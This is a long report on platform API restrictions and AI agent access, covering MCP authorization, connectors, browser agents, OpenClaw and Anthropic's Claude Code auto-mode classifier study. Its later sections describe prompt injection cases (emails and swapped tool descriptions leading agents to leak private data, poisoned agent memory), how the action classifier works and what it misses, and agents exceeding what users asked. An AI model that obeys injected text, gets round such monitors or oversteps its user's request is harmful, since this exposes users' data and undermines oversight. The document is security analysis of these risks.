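Two social networks closed their APIs much faster in 2023, largely to make money from them. On 2 February, Twitter announced that free access would end a week later (Hendrix, 2023, *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*). Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous autumn, said the aim was to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators" and suggested a price of $100 a month.

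Twitter missed its deadline for introducing paid API access more than once, according to BetaNews' *Twitter delays the rollout of paid API access yet again* (2023). It introduced paid tiers in March and had begun cutting off researchers by the end of May. The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) linked the change to Musk's attempts to make money from the service.

Academics lost much of their access to Twitter data. Computing's *Twitter confirms* reported that under the old terms, qualified researchers could collect 10 million tweets a month and search the full archive. The new basic tier allowed only low use, and Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) put the price of research access at up to $210,000 a month. In June, a research group at the University of Southern California found that its monthly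 limit had dropped from 10 million tweets to 1,500.

The timing was especially bad for Ünver, a computational social scientist in Istanbul. Four days after Twitter announced that it planned to end free data access, an earthquake struck Turkey and Syria, and he was helping the relief effort. Nature's *Researchers scramble as Twitter plans to end free data access* reported that Twitter data was helping to produce maps used to direct the response.

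Reddit, a network of discussion forums, announced in April 2023 that it would charge for its API, and the charges began on 1 July. The price was 24 cents per 1,000 requests, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, which would cost about $1.7 million. Its developer, Christian Selig, who had used the API free for eight years, put the cost at $20 million a year and closed the app on 30 June, according to MacRumors' *Popular Reddit App Apollo Shutting Down on June 30* (2023).

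Developers had only 30 days between learning Reddit's API price and having to pay it, according to AppAdvice's *Popular Third-Party Reddit App Apollo Will Shut Down June 30* (2023). Apollo, BaconReader, Boost, Reddit Is Fun and Sync all closed. Thousands of forums went dark in protest, and users worried about moderation and accessibility, according to the Associated Press' *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023), but Reddit kept its prices.

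These withdrawals were among the most effective if the only measure is whether free access ended. Both companies controlled the servers, had a strong motive, and did not wait for developers to adapt. The long delays in the other cases were therefore partly a choice, though such delays can protect users from suddenly losing an app, as Apollo's users did.

However, neither company was applying least privilege, because charging for access selects developers by what they can afford, which has little to do with what data they need. A well-funded manipulator can pay $100 a month more easily than a university group can pay $210,000.

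### Scraping the pages that stayed public

Closing an API doesn't remove the web pages that show the same posts, so outsiders can still scrape them by using a program to load the pages and copy the text. They can also scrape a search engine that has already collected the posts. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, describes the company SerpApi as offering in effect "an unauthorized API for search engine result pages".

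Reddit sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity in October 2025, alleging that they wrongly obtained its users' posts from Google's search results (MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026)). On 31 July 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The same month, another judge dismissed Google's own lawsuit against SerpApi, though Google may file it again.

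Critics think Reddit's lawsuit threatens the open web. Masnick made this case in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), soon after Reddit sued. He also pointed out that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit.

In a separate case, Reddit accused the AI company Anthropic of scraping its site directly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reported that the judge found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement and cited an alleged 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots. The dispute at that stage was over which court should hear the claims, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the scraping was lawful.

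Scraping weakens the argument for closing an API as a safeguard. With an API, the company can identify each developer, limit what they collect and revoke their token. A scraper may not identify itself, and the company may have to go to court to stop it.

European regulators meanwhile pushed for more access. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers access to public data, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). X had 90 working days to fix that failure (European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

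In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026), but X and Musk are still asking an EU court to annul the decision. In September the US government applied to join the case on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

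### Restrictions as a weapon against rivals

A platform may restrict an API to block competitors as well as to raise revenue. In December 2020, New York, 45 other states, the District of Columbia and Guam accused Facebook of an "open first–closed later" strategy. They alleged that Facebook attracted developers to build up its network, then cut off those who might compete with it. The FTC filed a similar complaint the same day.

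The complaints focus on two rules. In 2011, shortly after Google launched Google+, Facebook banned apps on its site from linking to competing social networks. In 2013 it required developers to get its permission before using its API to promote, or export user data to, any product that replicated one of Facebook's core products.

Vine, Twitter's app for six-second videos, launched on 24 January 2013 and let users find their Facebook friends. Within hours, a Facebook executive proposed shutting off Vine's access that day unless anyone objected. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, replied, "Yup, go for it."

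Circle, an app for local news and events, lost access that December. Its chief executive said that within 48 hours it had fixed every violation Facebook cited, but Facebook refused to restore access. A Facebook manager wrote that "replicating core functionality" was a problem that "can't be 'fixed'". The FTC alleged that Circle had been gaining 600,000 to 800,000 users a day and that this fell to nearly zero.

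The states also objected to the 2014 version of the API, which ended new apps' access to friends' data. That version required developers to get Facebook's approval before using many functions, and the states alleged that Facebook refused apps it classed as competitors. If so, Facebook used the same review process both to protect people's data and to keep out rivals.

Facebook won in court on the API rules. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that even a monopolist may generally refuse to share its API with competitors. A narrow exception applies when a company ends a profitable arrangement with a rival and accepts a short-term loss to drive it out. The judge thought that some of the 2013 cut-offs might have broken the law in this way, but they were too old for the FTC to obtain an injunction against them.

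The states lost their appeal to the D.C. Circuit in *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023). The court called the seven cut-offs the states cited "a drop in the bucket" compared with the 10 million apps and websites connected to Facebook. It also saw no point in banning a rule that Facebook had dropped in December 2018. But a count of apps is a poor measure here, as it was for Facebook's exception list, because most of those 10 million were never going to compete with Facebook.

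The FTC's case went to trial over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, without the API claims. Meta won on 18 November 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025)). The judge found no proof that Meta holds a monopoly now, regardless of whether it held one when it bought the two companies, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026 (Associated Press, 2026), but its notice mentions only the purchases.

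The API claims never reached trial, and the rulings don't establish that the cut-offs protected anyone. Circle's experience suggests judging a cut-off instead by whether a developer who fixes the stated problem gets access back, and whether the platform's own products follow the same rule as everyone else's. Microsoft's plan to move Defender onto the same new interface as its competitors meets the second condition. Facebook's rule on core functions failed both because it defined the problem as competing with Facebook.

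### What notorious cases can't show

Cases such as Word macros and Facebook's sharing of friends' data with apps are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often opening an API before safeguards exist causes harm. Measuring that would require taking all the platforms that opened a broad API in a given period and counting how many later had a serious incident, which nobody seems to have done.

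The choice of cases probably also exaggerates how long platforms take to act, because a company that noticed a problem after six months and quietly fixed it would be unlikely to become famous for it. Such a company may also have had better methods than any in the table.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because some harm is never discovered. A platform with no known misuse may have kept records too poor to reveal it. Google had only two weeks of logs when it investigated the Google+ bug, and Facebook couldn't trace most of the data it had released.

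Openness also had large benefits. Some of the best evidence comes from the complaint by the states, which had little reason to flatter Facebook. Developers gained users, and people could sign in to new apps more easily and find their friends there. Facebook gained features it didn't have the resources to build, and one outside developer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue in 2011. Twitter's API supported research on weather disasters and misinformation for years, and much of that work became impossible or unaffordable when free access ended.

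A cautious platform would have lost some uses of its API, but probably not most. Researchers using Twitter data worked largely with public posts. Signing in with a Facebook account, or sharing a news article from another site, didn't require access to a friend's photos or religion. Some uses did need friends' data, such as the music service Pandora's ability to recommend songs based on what a listener's friends liked. A stricter API would have required those friends' permission first.

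## How AI agents were given access to tools and accounts

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot without tools can only write text. To search a mailbox, edit a file or press buttons on a web page, an agent needs the same kinds of access as earlier calendar apps and browser extensions. AI companies opened this access in stages from 2023. Unlike Facebook in 2010, they publicly named the main danger at the start.

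### ChatGPT plugins in 2023

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT call other companies' APIs. Twelve companies made the first ones, among them Expedia, Slack and Zapier. Each developer wrote a description of what their plugin could do, and ChatGPT used that description to decide when to call the plugin.

ChatGPT plugins launched with several safeguards, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). Only a small group of users got access at first, and they chose which plugins to switch on when they started a conversation. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could fetch web pages but not submit forms, so it couldn't place an order or post a comment. Its plugin for running code had no internet connection. Before the launch, testers looking for ways to misuse plugins found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and carry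 out prompt injection.

Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an AI agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. Within three months of the launch of ChatGPT plugins, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could use prompt injection to make ChatGPT expose a user's private email through the plugins. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about such attacks, called this demonstration the first working example he had seen.

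OpenAI put its tightest technical limits on the two plugins it ran itself. Those limits did little to protect someone who combined an outside plugin that read web pages with another that could access their email. OpenAI retired plugins in 2024, but other companies kept the basic design, in which a model selects outside tools based on their descriptions.

### MCP started without authorization

Plugins worked only with ChatGPT. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents find and call outside tools. A program called an MCP server makes a service's tools available to any AI app that follows the standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other services.

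The first Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers were programs that Claude's desktop app started on the user's computer (Willison, 2024). Anthropic promised tools for remote servers soon afterwards. At launch, authorization was "not currently part of the core MCP specification", according to the protocol's *Overview* (2024), though developers could add their own. This gap was reasonable for a local program, which has no remote users to identify. But a local program normally runs with all the permissions of the person who starts it, as an Office macro does.

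Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) held that AI apps "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but "must" is binding in that document only when written in capitals, and here it was in lower case. The separate page on tools used capitals but only made a recommendation, stating that a person "SHOULD always" be able to refuse a tool call. Model Context Protocol (2024) also advised apps to keep a log. The specification acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce its own safety principles, so an AI app could run tools without asking anyone and still work with every MCP server.

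### One tool call, step by step

Suppose someone has connected an AI app to a calendar service and asks the app, "When is my flight on Friday?" The calendar service runs a remote MCP server that requires authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and *Authorization* (2026) describe how the call works under the July 2026 version of the standard.

1. The AI app requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. One tool might be called "find_events", with the description "Search the user's calendar" and a date as its input.

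2. The app gives the model these descriptions together with the user's question.

3. The model chooses find_events and fills in Friday's date. It only writes the request, and the app has to send it. At this point the app should let the user refuse, but the standard still doesn't require this.

4. The app sends the request with an access token. It got the token earlier through an OAuth grant much like the one for the calendar app in the first example. The server had refused a request without a token and named the scope it needed, and the user had then agreed on a consent screen.

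5. The server checks that the token is valid, that an authorization server issued it for this MCP server and not another, and that its scope covers the request. If the scope is too narrow, the server names the missing one and the app can ask the user for it.

6. The server looks up Friday's events and returns them as text. The app passes the text to the model, which either answers the user or chooses another tool.

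The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the authorization server and the MCP server may belong to different companies. When an app needs another scope, it requests that scope along with those it requested before, so the token tends to grant more access as the app is used.

The model receives outside text twice during this call. The tool descriptions in the second step come from the calendar company, but the result in the sixth step may include text written by almost anyone, because strangers can send calendar invitations.

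### Three kinds of access that are dangerous together

An ordinary calendar app only displays the text of an invitation. A language model receives the user's question, the tool descriptions and the invitation as one stream of text. It can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's, as MCP's maintainers acknowledged on their blog in March 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

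A successful prompt injection against a chatbot without tools may produce only a misleading answer. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text from outside, and a way to send information out. Suppose an agent that can read someone's email and files and send messages is summarising their new mail. An attacker could send an email containing instructions to find a private document and forward it to a stranger, and if the agent followed them, the document would be stolen.

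Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. For example, an agent that reads private files but never sees outside text is much harder for a stranger to manipulate. Removing one doesn't prevent every kind of damage, though, because an agent that can delete files can cause harm without sending anything.

OAuth provides little protection here. The agent presents a genuine token that the user granted and whose scope covers the action, so every check in the fifth step succeeds. The server cannot detect that an email prompted the agent to send the document.

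Least privilege also becomes harder to apply, because the danger depends on which tools the user has combined. The maintainers give the example of a tool that searches email, which can't be judged safe or dangerous without knowing what else the agent can do. Someone might connect a mailbox in January and a web browser in March, and each request would seem reasonable, but neither consent screen would show the combination.

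### How OAuth came to MCP

The Model Context Protocol added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, four months after its launch. The same revision introduced labels for tools, such as "read-only" and "destructive" (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

An AI app is supposed to treat any unlabelled MCP tool as potentially destructive. But a server's developer writes the labels, and a malicious developer can label a tool "read-only" when it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the design discussions how an app could use such a label "knowing that it's not trustable". The project decided to tell apps not to trust a server's labels unless they trust the server. According to the maintainers, most apps trust any server that a user has installed.

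In June 2025 the Model Context Protocol project began requiring AI apps to name the server they want a token for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for other servers (Model Context Protocol (2025)). That November it added a way for apps to request scopes gradually, called "incremental scope consent" (Model Context Protocol (2025)).

Developers were slow to adopt these improvements. In January 2026 the June rules were still more widely used than the November ones, according to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026). The July 2026 revision tightened the checks an app makes on the server that issues its tokens. It also set a minimum of twelve months' notice before a feature is removed (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers will welcome the notice, but it can also keep an unsafe feature available for longer. Facebook gave existing apps a year before cutting off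 their access to friends' data, and Kogan's app collected that data during the year.

Authorization in MCP is still optional.

### The National Security Agency's warning

By 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and many programming tools supported MCP, as TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* noted. In May the US National Security Agency, which helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, published guidance for organisations that use MCP. The guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), concluded that the standard's spread "has outpaced the development of its security model".

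According to NSA guidance, many MCP servers have no authentication, and many that do have it don't separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. The MCP standard doesn't set rules for how long tokens last or when a server must replace them. Logs are often missing or not detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did. The NSA also warned that some popular servers are no longer maintained.

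The agency was particularly concerned that, even where users must approve a server, its operator can often change what the server does afterwards without asking them again. A tool that was harmless when a user approved it could later gain access to sensitive data.

The guidance includes two cases in which researchers showed how such weaknesses could expose private data. In one, users gave GitHub's MCP server general permission to act for them in both their public and private code repositories, so a manipulated agent could copy private material into a public repository. Separate permission for each repository would have limited this, much as Google Drive's per-file scope limits which files an app can open.

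In the other case, the researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server, which presented a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it later. The new description misled the agent into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted server. Neither the user nor WhatsApp had to approve anything new. Both cases were demonstrations, so they show that the attacks worked but not how often criminals use them. In the Vercel breach, by contrast, an intruder used a token stolen from an AI agent company and needed no prompt injection.

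The NSA recommends measures that would be familiar to anyone who secures ordinary software. It advises organisations to keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data, run each tool in a restricted environment, and log every call with its exact inputs. It also advises them to search their networks for unauthorised MCP servers and to block outgoing connections except to approved addresses, which removes one of Willison's three ingredients. These measures are voluntary, and a small company without security staff is unlikely to carry out many of them.

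### Connectors that change after approval

Most people open a directory in Claude or ChatGPT and choose a ready-made connector for a service such as email or file storage, rather than setting up an MCP server themselves.

Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* divides the process of giving a chatbot access into two stages. The user first connects the account, then permits the chatbot to use particular tools. The second stage is a useful safeguard because a user who has connected a mailbox can let the chatbot read email but not send it. The campaign group expects many users to choose permanent approval to avoid repeated questions, as they do with cookie banners.

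The tools behind a connector can also change. PromptArmor, a security company that sells connector monitoring, tracked 2,517 connectors for Claude and ChatGPT over six weeks from mid-May 2026. The company reported in *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* that 931 of them, or 37 percent, changed in some way. Existing connectors gained 1,686 tools, and developers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions.

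Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write data rose from 3 to 10, and the number that could destroy data rose from 0 to 4. A person who connected Dropbox in May so that an agent could find files might have had a connector by July that could also delete them.

The company has an interest in making connectors look unstable. Its headline figure of one change every nine minutes amounts to about 6,700 changes in six weeks across the entire catalogue, and 18 vendors accounted for 1,898 of them, led by Datadog with 310. A change may be as minor as a corrected typing error in a description. Only 21 connectors underwent the most worrying kind of change, from just reading data to being able to create, edit or delete it.

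PromptArmor also found that connectors requested only 86 new OAuth scopes during the same period, compared with 1,686 new tools, which suggests that most of the new tools worked within access people had already granted. A consent screen appears when a connector needs a new scope, but a new tool that fits an existing scope doesn't require one, a weakness that Chrome extensions share.

During the study, OpenAI added a field to ChatGPT in which a connector's developer can write general instructions for the model. By the end of June, 283 connectors used it, most of them to help the agent use their tools properly. The developer of one connector, Aleph, used it to instruct agents to submit feedback whenever a tool gave poor results, and this feedback could include confidential material the user was working on.

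Data can also travel further than the user expects. In a separate review, *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor judged that 189 of 487 Claude connectors had tools that probably pass requests to a second AI service. If someone asks Claude to search their Zoom meetings, one of Zoom's twelve AI subcontractors may process the query. Only 386 of the 7,517 tools, about 5 percent, fell into this category.

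Both directories were also growing quickly. Between early May and the end of June, ChatGPT's went from 1,014 connectors to 1,933, and the number of tools in it nearly tripled to 20,214. OpenAI marked 2,415 of these tools as able to delete or overwrite data, a safeguard that at least lets administrators find them.

### Agents in the browser

Connectors still work through an API, so the service can limit a connector's access or revoke its token. A browser agent doesn't need an API because it looks at web pages, clicks and types as a person would, and it can use any site where the user has signed in. Desktop agents do the same with other programs on a computer. When an agent reads mail this way, the email provider sees only its customer reading mail, as with browser extensions.

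OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome the following month. Their safeguards relied heavily on supervision. In documentation quoted by Privacy International, OpenAI describes confirmations before important actions, monitoring for prompt injection, and a "watch mode" that requires the user's attention on certain sites, but acknowledges that these measures "don't eliminate all risks". Anthropic warned that attackers could trick Claude into sending them private information, and recommended that users monitor it and stop it if it did anything unexpected.

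These warnings are honest, but they leave the hardest part, supervising the agent, to the user. People give an agent a task such as booking a restaurant so that they can do something else, and having to watch every click defeats that purpose. Privacy International argues that AI companies should settle who bears the risk before they sell this access.

The security company Manifold found a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let another extension in the same browser start some of Claude's built-in tasks and have it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The flaw was most serious for people who had chosen the "Act without asking" mode, because Claude then read the data silently. Manifold told Anthropic about the flaw in May 2026, and it still worked eight releases later, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026).

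### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent first released in November 2025, had far more freedom than the big companies' products did. People run it on their own machines, and it can use local files, email, calendars and the command line. It can act on a schedule without a new request from its owner. It can also extend itself by installing add-ons called skills or by changing its own code.

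It spread quickly. By May 2026, more than 360,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, making it the sixth most popular project there, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). Developers had also reported more than 100 security vulnerabilities in it, 5 of them critical.

Skills have been the clearest source of trouble. A skill is mostly a written description of how to do something, though it can include programs. Marketplaces offer more than a million of them. In February 2026 VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, documented hundreds of malicious skills. The project then arranged for VirusTotal to scan skills in its marketplace, but people had already installed many of them. Scanning works less well for skills than for programs because the same written description can lead an agent to different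 actions, depending on the model and on whatever else the agent has read. A reviewer therefore can't fully predict what a skill will do.

Agents like OpenClaw usually have some protection from the start, such as limits on who can message them and standing instructions to resist prompt injection. But those instructions are only more text to the model, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override them.

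The researchers tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, two of which put security first. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's working memory. They also ran file access checks with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could get past the checks. Operating systems have separated such parts for decades, and the researchers think many of the weaknesses could be fixed the same way. Some can't be, because an agent that reads the web and acts on what it finds must always mix outside text with its owner's wishes to some degree.

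Long-term memory makes a successful attack last longer. In a 2026 experiment described by The Next Web, researchers sent emails to an inbox connected to a personal agent, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its memory without warning the user. A normal prompt injection ends with the conversation, but the saved instructions could affect every later session until somebody found and deleted them, even if the user disconnected the mailbox.

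### Limits on agents so far

Companies have begun to restrict some of this access, mostly to protect their own services. In May 2025 Slack limited how quickly commercial apps outside its marketplace could read conversation histories, to one request a minute and 15 messages per request. At that rate an app would need more than six weeks to copy a million messages. The limit affected AI search tools that build their own index of a company's conversations. Slack's owner, Salesforce, also sells AI search.

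Slack remained open to agents, however, and those that users connect can now do more in the workspace. PromptArmor found that the Slack connector grew from 14 tools to 32 in the summer of 2026, with new ones to create channels, invite people and delete messages. Outside companies now have a harder time copying the archive, which limits the damage from one stolen token, but the new tools add the ability to write and send, which a prompt injection attack needs.

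In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary visitor. Perplexity argued that people are entitled to choose software to act for them. The two companies disagree about whether the agent needs Amazon's permission as well as the user's. A user can share their own password, but the account is on Amazon's servers, and OAuth would have required both the user and Amazon to agree.

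The broadest restriction so far is Google's January 2026 rule against autonomous apps in Android's accessibility service.

Defaults have changed less. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its MCP server that would prevent the leak researchers demonstrated, but users have to turn it on. Only about 17 percent do, though that is higher than the uptake of many optional safeguards.

### The EU orders Google to open Android to rival assistants

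The European Commission, by contrast, has pushed Google to give rival AI services more access to Android. On 27 January 2026, the day before Google's accessibility rule took effect, it opened proceedings on how Google must provide that access. Google had reserved many of Android's most useful functions for its own assistant, Gemini. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms, requires Google to give competitors the same access to the operating system as its own services get.

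The European Commission adopted its final decision on 16 July. According to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must open eleven Android features free of charge, on other manufacturers' phones as well as its own. Most must be available in Android 18, by 1 August 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

One of the eleven is screen automation, in which an assistant operates other apps in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. For example, it could open a shopping list and order each item from a supermarket's app. Google stopped other companies from doing much the same thing through the accessibility service. Under the decision, Google will have to offer rivals the route it built for Gemini, but it doesn't have to reopen the accessibility route.

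The Commission also tried to set safeguards before access begins. For five of the features, including screen automation and access to data that apps store on the phone, Google may require rivals to meet privacy and security standards. Google must publish the final terms by 1 May 2027, three months before access is due, and decide each application within four weeks. Independent certifiers will take part, and Google may not add commercial conditions. Users must also agree before an assistant gets any of this access.

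Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the certification scheme for returning to Google some of the discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed. Facebook's reviewers had similar discretion when they decided which competitors could use its API. The deadlines and outside certifiers make it harder for Google to stall a rival, although much will depend on how strict its standards are and whether Gemini must also meet them.

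Ambient data, which includes live input from the phone's microphone, camera and screen, is not among the five restricted features. Rivals will get it without certification, on the same consent conditions as Google's own services. The phone's owner can consent, but other people in the room will not see the prompt.

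## Who approves an agent's actions: users, classifiers or fixed rules

A consent screen determines which services an AI agent can use. Once connected, the agent may take hundreds of actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and someone or something has to decide whether each one goes ahead. AI companies have mostly left these decisions to users, through approval prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people judge these prompts in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and a week later it stopped asking users for approval by default.

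### One dangerous command in each session

Claude Code writes and runs programs on the user's computer. In its original mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a separate language model, called a classifier, checks these actions and allows or blocks them.

For the study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the command did no harm.

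The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 percent, which suggests that people can't be relied on to catch the classifier's mistakes. Using both checks on every command would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

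The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, but some of it may be because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth.

### What people approve in ordinary use

Outside the study, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic contrasts it with the plans Claude presents for approval, which users reject 39 percent of the time. Some of those users surely just want a different design, but the gap suggests that people read a plan more closely than the latest in a long series of commands.

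Many users have partly or completely turned off permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of that group had a rule broad enough to let almost any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. For these users, the classifier replaces very little human review.

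Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

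This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Programmers who work on live databases may well prefer to approve each command themselves, and their sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if the prompts worked well. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often an ordinary session causes harm.

On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had set a different mode. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps, so the change affects more than just programmers.

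### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that many actions never reach the classifier. Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, since reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later. The classifier checks commands, web requests and most other actions in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action at greater length and often allows it.

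The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed the tool results because they could contain prompt injection. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

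In tests before the August study, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. This figure matters as much as the catch rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but also stop the agent from doing any work.

The classifier did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and let through about 9 of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

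### Reasons to be cautious about the 89 percent

Anthropic tested its own product and benefits if people trust the result, because they can then leave Claude working for hours. The testers were paid and had none of their own work at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual, though knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. The study is poor evidence of how well an expert would check each command on a critical system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

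The classifier missed about one in nine of the commands, all of which were plainly dangerous. If an agent attempted ten such commands and the misses were independent, at least one would get through about 69 percent of the time. If the testers were approving the commands instead, that would be close to certain. Outside researchers have also got harmful actions past the classifier.

Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so the result shows much more about the models' resistance to such attacks than about the classifier.

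In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that a classifier is better than constant approval prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

### Two findings of 17 percent

The share of testers in Anthropic's study who refused a dangerous command early in a session happens to match the 17 percent of people in the Berkeley laboratory study who looked at Android's permission list, but the two figures measure different things. The Berkeley study counted everyone who looked, whatever they did next, and its coupon app gave participants no obvious reason to refuse. Anthropic's study counted only people who refused, so a tester who read the command carefully, misunderstood it and clicked "approve" counted as a failure.

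More than 13.6 percent of Anthropic's testers may therefore have been paying attention. Fewer than 17 percent of the Android users would probably have stopped a dangerous app, since even people who read the permission list often misunderstood it. The Android users also faced a single decision before installation, while the testers faced a long series of decisions.

### Predicting what the user would choose

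Researchers have proposed several alternatives to asking the user to approve every action, and applying each to the same task shows how they differ. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Dana's latest email about next week's meeting and reply that the user can come on Friday. Dana's email includes a forwarded message from a stranger, with an instruction to send the user's whole inbox to the stranger's address. The agent follows that instruction.

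With ordinary approval prompts, the user would see a request to email Dana and another to email the stranger, and might well approve both. A classifier like Anthropic's would receive the user's request and the proposed email to the stranger, but not the text that prompted that email. It would probably block the email because the user never asked for it.

A third option is to predict what the user would have chosen. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each task, participants decided whether the assistant could share a certain kind of data with a certain tool, and whether it should ask again next time.

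The researchers then built a program to predict these decisions. It gives a language model the person's earlier choices, age group, education and attitude to privacy. It also draws on the decisions of other people who made similar choices.

In the email task, the program might find that this person has always let the mail tool use meeting details, and allow the reply without asking. The stranger's instruction is harder to handle because the history the program learns from records the user's request, the kind of data and the tool, but not who will receive the email. If someone generally lets the mail tool use their messages, the program could therefore predict that they would approve, and allow the theft.

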